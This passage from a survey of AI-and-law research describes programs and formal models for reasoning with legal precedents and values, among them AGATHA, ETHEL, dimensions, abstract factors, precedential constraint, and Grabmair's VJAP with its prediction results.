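With CATE, a person still has to choose the precedents and constructors. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2004), in *AGATHA*, describe a program that makes these choices by simulating an argument between the two parties. The parties take turns, and each has five possible moves:

- cite a favourable precedent
- counter the opponent's precedent with one that matches the current case at least as closely
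- distinguish the opponent's precedent and cite another
- distinguish it and assert an arbitrary preference
- bring in all the factors of the current case and claim that the values on one's own side rank higher

Each move applies several constructors to produce a new theory. AGATHA keeps the theory only if it decides the current case for the party who made the move. On the animal cases, the program produced ten theories, some of them duplicates. These included the four main theories that Bench-Capon and Sartor had built by hand.

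One of the ten theories has the same rules and preferences as T3b, which leaves *Young* undecided in the model, but AGATHA decides the case for the defendant. The code tries rules one at a time and puts any rule that appears in no preference at the end of the list. This programming convention places the possession rule before the livelihood rule, although the parties were disputing which of the two should prevail.

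The number of theories the program can build grows quickly as precedents are added. *AGATHA* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2006), a longer article on the same program, starts from a dispute over a cocktail recipe. A restaurant owner named Mason had disclosed part of his recipe for "Lynchburg Lemonade" to a Jack Daniel's sales representative, and the distillery used the recipe in a national promotion. The program built 106 theories about this case with four precedents and 2,855 with eight. It had to search selectively to use all the available precedents.

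For this purpose Chorley and Bench-Capon wrote an evaluation function, ETHEL, which supplies the kind of combined measure that the 2003 article lacked. It adds three scores, each with a maximum of 100:

- **Simplicity.** A theory with one rule preference scores 100, and each further preference reduces the score by 10%. ETHEL then subtracts the percentage of preferences that are arbitrary, and two fifths of the percentage that rest only on value preferences.
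- **Cases explained.** This is the percentage of cases that the theory decides correctly, with half credit for those it leaves undecided.
- **Cases explained with all 26 factors.** ETHEL repeats the calculation after adding the remaining factors.

ETHEL then raises the total by 10% for each further step in the argument and by another 10% if the opponent has no reply. This last bonus is a rough substitute for safety. Chorley and Bench-Capon justify these numbers only by their practical effect, so ETHEL does not settle how much simplicity a court should give up for safety.

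They tried two ways of searching. One adapts A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising options first, to look for the best theory regardless of which party benefits. In the other, which is adversarial, each party looks three moves ahead and tries to limit the opponent's replies. The table gives the best results for Mason's case, out of 33 cases (the earlier 32 and a second version of *Mineral Deposits* with the missing information added).

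| Search | Precedents available | Theories examined | Explained, factors in the theory | Explained, all 26 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 8, chosen by hand | 2,855 | 30 | 31 |
| A* | All | 2,427 | 31 | 30 |
| Adversarial | All | 779 | 30 | 31 |

Chorley and Bench-Capon consider this result comparable to that of IBP, which had decided 91.4% of a larger collection of cases correctly in Brüninghaus and Ashley's own tests, where the next best method reached 86.5%. The comparison favours AGATHA, because it had only 33 cases to fit and used its success on them to guide the search, leaving no separate cases for testing. Chorley and Bench-Capon also see it as an advantage that AGATHA, unlike IBP, does not need an accepted legal model of the field. In this experiment, though, AGATHA's five values corresponded to IBP's five issues, so it already had much of that structure.

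The results depended heavily on the starting case. *Technicon*, with four factors for the plaintiff and three for the defendant, led to a theory that explained 31 cases. *Ferranti*, with one factor for the plaintiff and four for the defendant, led to a theory that explained only 8, or 24 with all the factors added. In a one-sided case the weaker party soon runs out of objections, so the stronger party has no need to refine its theory.

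The arguments were not always ones a lawyer would make. In the adversarial version of Mason's case, the distillery's side kept asserting the same arbitrary preference for its own factors, which forced Mason's side to cite one precedent after another. The A* version relied more on precedents and produced the theory that explained 31 cases, but under that theory the distillery would have won Mason's case, which Mason actually won. Chorley and Bench-Capon reply that the theory still identified the main weakness in his claim, which was that others could easily have copied the drink, and that the court awarded him very little in damages.

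## What did later work keep, change or drop?

The programs CATE and AGATHA implement only the basic model, in which a factor is either present or absent and every rule leads directly to a decision for one side. Bench-Capon and Sartor regarded both features as simplifications, and their 2003 article includes an extension to remove each one. Later researchers, often including Bench-Capon, made further changes to the model.

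### Degrees of control over an animal

The factor "no possession" treats a hunter who has only seen a fox in the same way as one who has mortally wounded it. In the first extension, the background contains dimensions instead of factors. The dimension for the plaintiff's control over the animal has six positions:

no contact → seen → started → wounded → mortally wounded → captured

"Started" means the hunter has roused the animal and begun the chase. As control increases, it becomes more certain that a decision for the plaintiff protects property rights. As control decreases, it becomes more certain that a decision for the defendant prevents litigation, because rewarding hunters for merely seeing or chasing an animal would encourage many others to sue.

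A party turns the dimension into a factor by choosing a cut-off point, the side that the factor favours and one value. The factor applies at the cut-off and at every position more favourable to that side. If the defendant sets the cut-off for "no possession" at mortal wounding, the factor covers everything short of capture. The plaintiff can use the same cut-off to create a "sure catch" factor, which covers mortal wounding and capture. A mortally wounded animal then gives each side a reason, which the definitions allow because the two reasons rest on different values.

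Suppose that a new case resembles *Pierson*, except that the plaintiff has wounded the fox. The defendant cites *Pierson* and argues that neither plaintiff had possession. The plaintiff replies with two factors of his own. The first favours the defendant if the hunter has got no further than starting the animal, which explains *Pierson*. The second favours the plaintiff if he has at least wounded it. His theory still explains the precedent, but now gives him the new case. HYPO allowed this kind of reply, but CATO had no dimensions and did not. (The article links the first factor to property and the second to less litigation, which its own definition rules out. The example works once the two values change places.)

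Dimensions also help with two earlier difficulties. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest that a factor for the plaintiff's motive could cover people who act out of concern for their neighbours as well as those earning a living. Foxes are vermin, so the plaintiff in *Pierson* would then have a reason on his side, which makes the dissent easier to understand. A fisherman whose rival takes fish he has already caught no longer needs the analyst to supply a factor for possession, because he can create one from the control dimension and link it to property.

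The parties also gain more freedom to draw lines that suit them, and precedents limit this only partly. A theory that explains *Pierson* by the plaintiff's lack of control must set the defendant's cut-off at "started" or further along, but the case does not show how much further.

Each factor comes from a single dimension, so a factor cannot express a trade-off between two dimensions. Bench-Capon gives an example from American constitutional law, where the police may search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause and the search is urgent enough, but people also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. When urgency and privacy are both moderate, a court has to balance them, so how urgent a search must be depends on how private the thing searched is. When both are extreme, the court needs a preference for one over the other, and Bench-Capon cites the 2003 model as a possible source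 of that preference. He and Rissland had called for a return to dimensions in 2001, but by his account work on them intensified only much later, with several papers in 2015 and 2016.

### Intermediate conclusions

The second extension adds abstract factors, which are intermediate conclusions that more concrete factors can support. Bench-Capon and Sartor illustrate them with a patient harmed in hospital because a doctor failed to provide a therapy. The patient had no contract with the doctor. In the only precedent, a court held a doctor liable for a similar omission, but that doctor had a contract with the patient.

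Harm to health is a reason to decide for the patient, and doing so promotes health. The doctor merely omitted to act, which is a reason to decide for the doctor, and doing so promotes liberty. The two sides disagree about what outweighed the omission in the precedent.

| Party | What outweighed the omission | Does it apply to the new case? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Harm to health | Yes |
| Doctor | Harm to health and a contract | No |
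| Patient | Harm to health and a warranty of careful treatment | Yes |
| Doctor | Harm to health, a warranty and consideration (something given in return) | No |

The patient's second theory contains the abstract factor. The patient argues that ordinary hospital practice implies a warranty of careful treatment, just as a contract does. This is CATO's move of downplaying a difference. The doctor replies that a contract also involves consideration, which the new case lacks. The patient could answer that the hospital was going to pay the doctor anyway, and the dispute could continue.

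These arguments have several steps, so Bench-Capon and Sartor need a new definition of when a theory explains a case. They adapt a logic by Prakken and Sartor in which an argument is a chain of rules and an opponent can attack any link. A defeated argument can recover if another argument defeats its attacker. A theory explains a case if an argument for the actual outcome survives these attacks.

In this example, the patient could reach the same result through values alone. The doctor's first theory implies that health and trust together outrank liberty. Treatment in a hospital also promotes trust, so by the model's axiom the patient's harm and the hospital setting together outweigh the omission. Bench-Capon and Sartor mention a similar proposal by Prakken, which they consider more restrictive. An abstract factor also explains why the contract and the hospital setting are alike.

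However, intermediate factors may also make cases seem more alike than they are. A court might think that an express contract establishes a warranty more firmly than hospital practice does, and that only the more firmly established warranty should outweigh an omission. Researchers who later built factor hierarchies into models of precedent disagreed about this problem. One response is to treat intermediate factors as dimensions, so that cases can establish them to different degrees.

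*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) separates the steps differently. Legal issues are at the top and generally provide necessary and sufficient conditions for the outcome. Once a court has decided the issues, the result follows largely by definition, so the court has to weigh reasons at a lower level.

### Which decisions remain open to a court?

The 2003 model lets each party choose which factors in a precedent to count. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) removed much of this freedom. It describes a precedent by all its factors, its outcome and the rule the court relied on. The rule's condition, called the reason, consists of some or all of the factors that favoured the winner.

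Let R be the court's reason and L the set of all the loser's factors in the case. The precedent ranks a reason A for the winning side above a reason B for the losing side if

R ⊆ A and B ⊆ L.

The court's reason, and any larger reason that includes it, outranks every reason the loser had in that case. A later court may decide a new case on a given rule only if the preferences from all the cases remain consistent, meaning that no two reasons outrank each other.

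Suppose that the court in *Keeble* relied only on the plaintiff's livelihood. The precedent then ranks that livelihood above lack of possession. *Pierson* adds no relevant preference, since the plaintiff there had no factors. The court in *Young* has these options:

| Winner in *Young* | Court's reason | Preference added | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | No possession | No possession over the plaintiff's livelihood | No |
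| Defendant | Defendant's livelihood | Defendant's livelihood over the plaintiff's | Yes |
| Defendant | No possession and defendant's livelihood | Both together over the plaintiff's livelihood | Yes |
| Plaintiff | Plaintiff's livelihood | Plaintiff's livelihood over both of the defendant's factors together | Yes |

Only the first option contradicts *Keeble*. The court can therefore decide for either side, but if it chooses the defendant, its reason must include his livelihood. The reason need not include possession too, although that would be wiser. If the defendant's livelihood alone were enough, a later court would have to favour a commercial fisherman who took fish that another had already caught, as long as the analyst recorded only the two livelihoods. If the reason combined livelihood and possession, the later court would be free to decide for either side.

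The result in *Young* depends on the rule in *Keeble*. If the court in *Keeble* relied on land ownership, either alone or together with livelihood, the court in *Young* could find for the defendant simply because the plaintiff lacked possession.

The plaintiff therefore can no longer use the argument behind T2, which ignored the defendant's livelihood. In the 2012 account that factor is part of the case whether or not the plaintiff mentions it, so *Keeble* does not require a decision in his favour. The defendant also cannot attribute the decision in *Keeble* to land ownership if the court relied on something else.

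Horty and Bench-Capon can fix the meaning of a precedent in this way because they assume that its rule is plain. They acknowledge that judges rarely if ever state such a rule, and they set aside the large literature on how to find it. Lawyers would still need something like the earlier model to argue about what *Keeble* decided.

Later work also changed the treatment of precedents over time. Horty and Bench-Capon observe that users of the 2003 model start a new theory for each new case. In their own account, each decision adds preferences to those already in force, and a court changes the law for later courts when it distinguishes a precedent.

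The 2012 account defines constraint by comparing only sets of factors, not values, which makes precedents less informative. In Roth's example of the plaintiff who supports his family, the 2003 model extends the earlier decision through a shared value. In the 2012 account, the later court is free to decide either way because the factors differ. That is a reasonable description of what a court must do, but it leaves out the argument from the shared value, which might well persuade the court.

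The 2012 account also limits how precedents can be combined. Suppose three cases show that a plaintiff's factor p₁ outweighs a defendant's factor d₁, that d₁ outweighs p₂, and that p₂ outweighs d₂. Under the 2012 definition, it does not follow that p₁ outweighs d₂. Horty and Bench-Capon say that the 2003 model, because it uses values, allows such chains only for factors that promote the same value. But the 2003 definitions make all preferences transitive, so they allow these chains whichever values the factors promote.

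### Arguments instead of whole theories

Other work kept the values but made individual arguments the unit of debate instead of whole theories. In 2003 Bench-Capon also published an account of value-based argumentation. Horty and Bench-Capon trace the use of the term "values" in this context to that account. In it, each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values in its own way. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

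In value-based argumentation, the audience supplies the ranking of values, whereas in the 2003 model the parties take it from precedents. In *Young*, one argument supports the plaintiff because he was earning a living, and another supports the defendant because the plaintiff lacked possession. An audience that ranks productivity above reducing litigation will accept the first and reject the second. If the defendant adds that he was earning a living too, the two livelihood arguments promote the same value, so each successfully attacks the other. The 2003 model reaches the same deadlock.

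In 2013 Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues combined precedents and values in argument schemes, standard patterns of inference that an opponent can challenge. They started from the 2003 model's description of cases and factors, including the value attached to each factor, and expressed the reasoning in ASPIC+, a general formal framework for argumentation. The plaintiff's theory T2 can then be written as a chain of inferences from *Keeble* to a value preference, and from that preference to *Young*. The defendant can attack the first step by pointing to the ownership of the land in *Keeble*, without building a complete theory in reply. A precise framework also makes it easier to compare versions of the method and prove results about them.

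### Values that count for more or less

In Bench-Capon and Sartor's basic model, a decision either promotes a value or does not. They left open whether it can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree. In his 2016 dissertation, *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, Grabmair gave values numerical weights. He cites the 2003 model for the idea that decided cases together form a theory of an area of law.

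Grabmair's program, VJAP, deals with trade secrets and uses four values: the plaintiff's property interest, the plaintiff's interest in confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's ability to use public information. One fact can affect several values. For example, a plaintiff who took no security measures has waived both the property and confidentiality interests to some extent. The program represents the strength of such effects with 55 weights, each between 0 and 1.

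VJAP divides a claim into five basic issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the plaintiff kept it secret. If the factors on an issue conflict, the program weighs their effects on the values and looks for a precedent with the same conflict, even if its factors are different. For example, bribing an employee and using invasive techniques to obtain information both violate fair competition, so a case about one can support an argument about the other. The opponent can point out a factor that distinguishes the precedent, which lowers the program's confidence in the comparison by the weight of that factor's effects. A party that is weak on one issue can argue that its strength on another should compensate.

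This design partly answers Roth's objection that a conflict between two values should not always be resolved the same way. In VJAP, the result depends on which facts affect the values, how strongly, and which issue is in dispute.

The program calculates its confidence that the plaintiff has a valid claim and predicts a win for the plaintiff if this exceeds 0.5. It learns the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve its predictions on past cases. Grabmair tested several versions on 121 cases. The most accurate version could cite only precedents older than the case in question. When he trained it on 120 cases and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every case, it predicted 102 of the 121 correctly (84.3%). This equalled the accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. When he held out larger groups of cases, its accuracy was 82.1%, slightly below that of the best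 machine learning method.

Plaintiffs won 74 of the cases, so always predicting a win for the plaintiff would have been right 61% of the time. This test gives stronger evidence than the earlier tests of the 2003 model because it used more cases and the program had not seen the ones it was predicting. Grabmair still cautions that the collection was too small for a statistically rigorous assessment, and *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (Grabmair, 2017) describes the results as competitive on a limited dataset.

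Versions of the program that could cite precedents also predicted better than one that only balanced values. Grabmair concludes that following precedent acted almost as a fifth value. The program wrongly predicted *Franke*, in which the plaintiff won because the defendant had used deception, although three factors favoured the defendant. To predict this case correctly, the program would have to give deception so much weight that it would probably get other cases wrong.

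The weights are harder to interpret. Some stayed high or low across the 121 rounds of training, which differed by only one case. But the weight for how far a non-competition agreement protects confidentiality was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. One can infer little from such a weight about what courts value, even if the predictions are good.

VJAP also generates English text for its arguments, which naive Bayes cannot do. Grabmair found the arguments plausible, but he did not compare them with the judges' opinions and did not expect them to match very well.

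### Changes in society

Courts may decide the same kind of case differently at different times, which makes it hard to fit all the decisions into one theory. Bench-Capon and Sartor outline a solution that Sartor developed in a 2002 article. The link between a factor and a value combines the judgment that the value is worth pursuing with the factual claim that deciding cases in a certain way will promote it. Whether that claim is true depends on social and economic conditions.

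Sartor attaches times to the links between factors and values, so a theory can explain opposite decisions on the same factors if the effects of the rule changed between them. For example, hunting once contributed to productivity, so protecting hunters promoted that value. In a modern industrial country, hunting may instead drive away hikers and wildlife watchers and so harm the hotels and guides that depend on them. A court that still values productivity might then stop protecting hunters.

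This lets courts depart from earlier decisions without changing their priorities. It also makes an awkward precedent easy to explain away, because a party can always claim that conditions have changed. That claim is convincing only with evidence from outside the case law, such as figures on what hunting and tourism contribute to the economy.

### From facts to factors

Most of these models still rely on a person to read each judgment and record its factors. Horty and Bench-Capon note that judges rarely mention factors as such, although recurring phrases like "imminent danger" can reveal them. In trade secrets law, analysts could also consult the Restatement of Torts. By 2005, Brüninghaus and Ashley had begun to automate the identification of factors from the texts of decisions.

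Having to analyse cases by hand limits how large a collection researchers can study. Bench-Capon estimated that fitting a statistical boundary between plaintiffs' and defendants' cases in HYPO's 13 dimensions would take hundreds or even thousands of cases. He doubted many people would analyse so many by hand. He added that where large collections exist, researchers tend to apply machine learning to them instead.

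In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson use dimensions at this stage to organize the facts and help determine which factors are present. They think that precedential constraint then needs only the factors, and that adding dimensions to its rules, as some researchers had done, is an unnecessary complication. A factor can depend on several dimensions at once, so a trade-off such as the one between urgency and privacy can be settled before anyone compares the case with precedents. In the 2003 extension, by contrast, choosing the cut-off point is part of building a theory, and each side can choose again when the other cites a new case.
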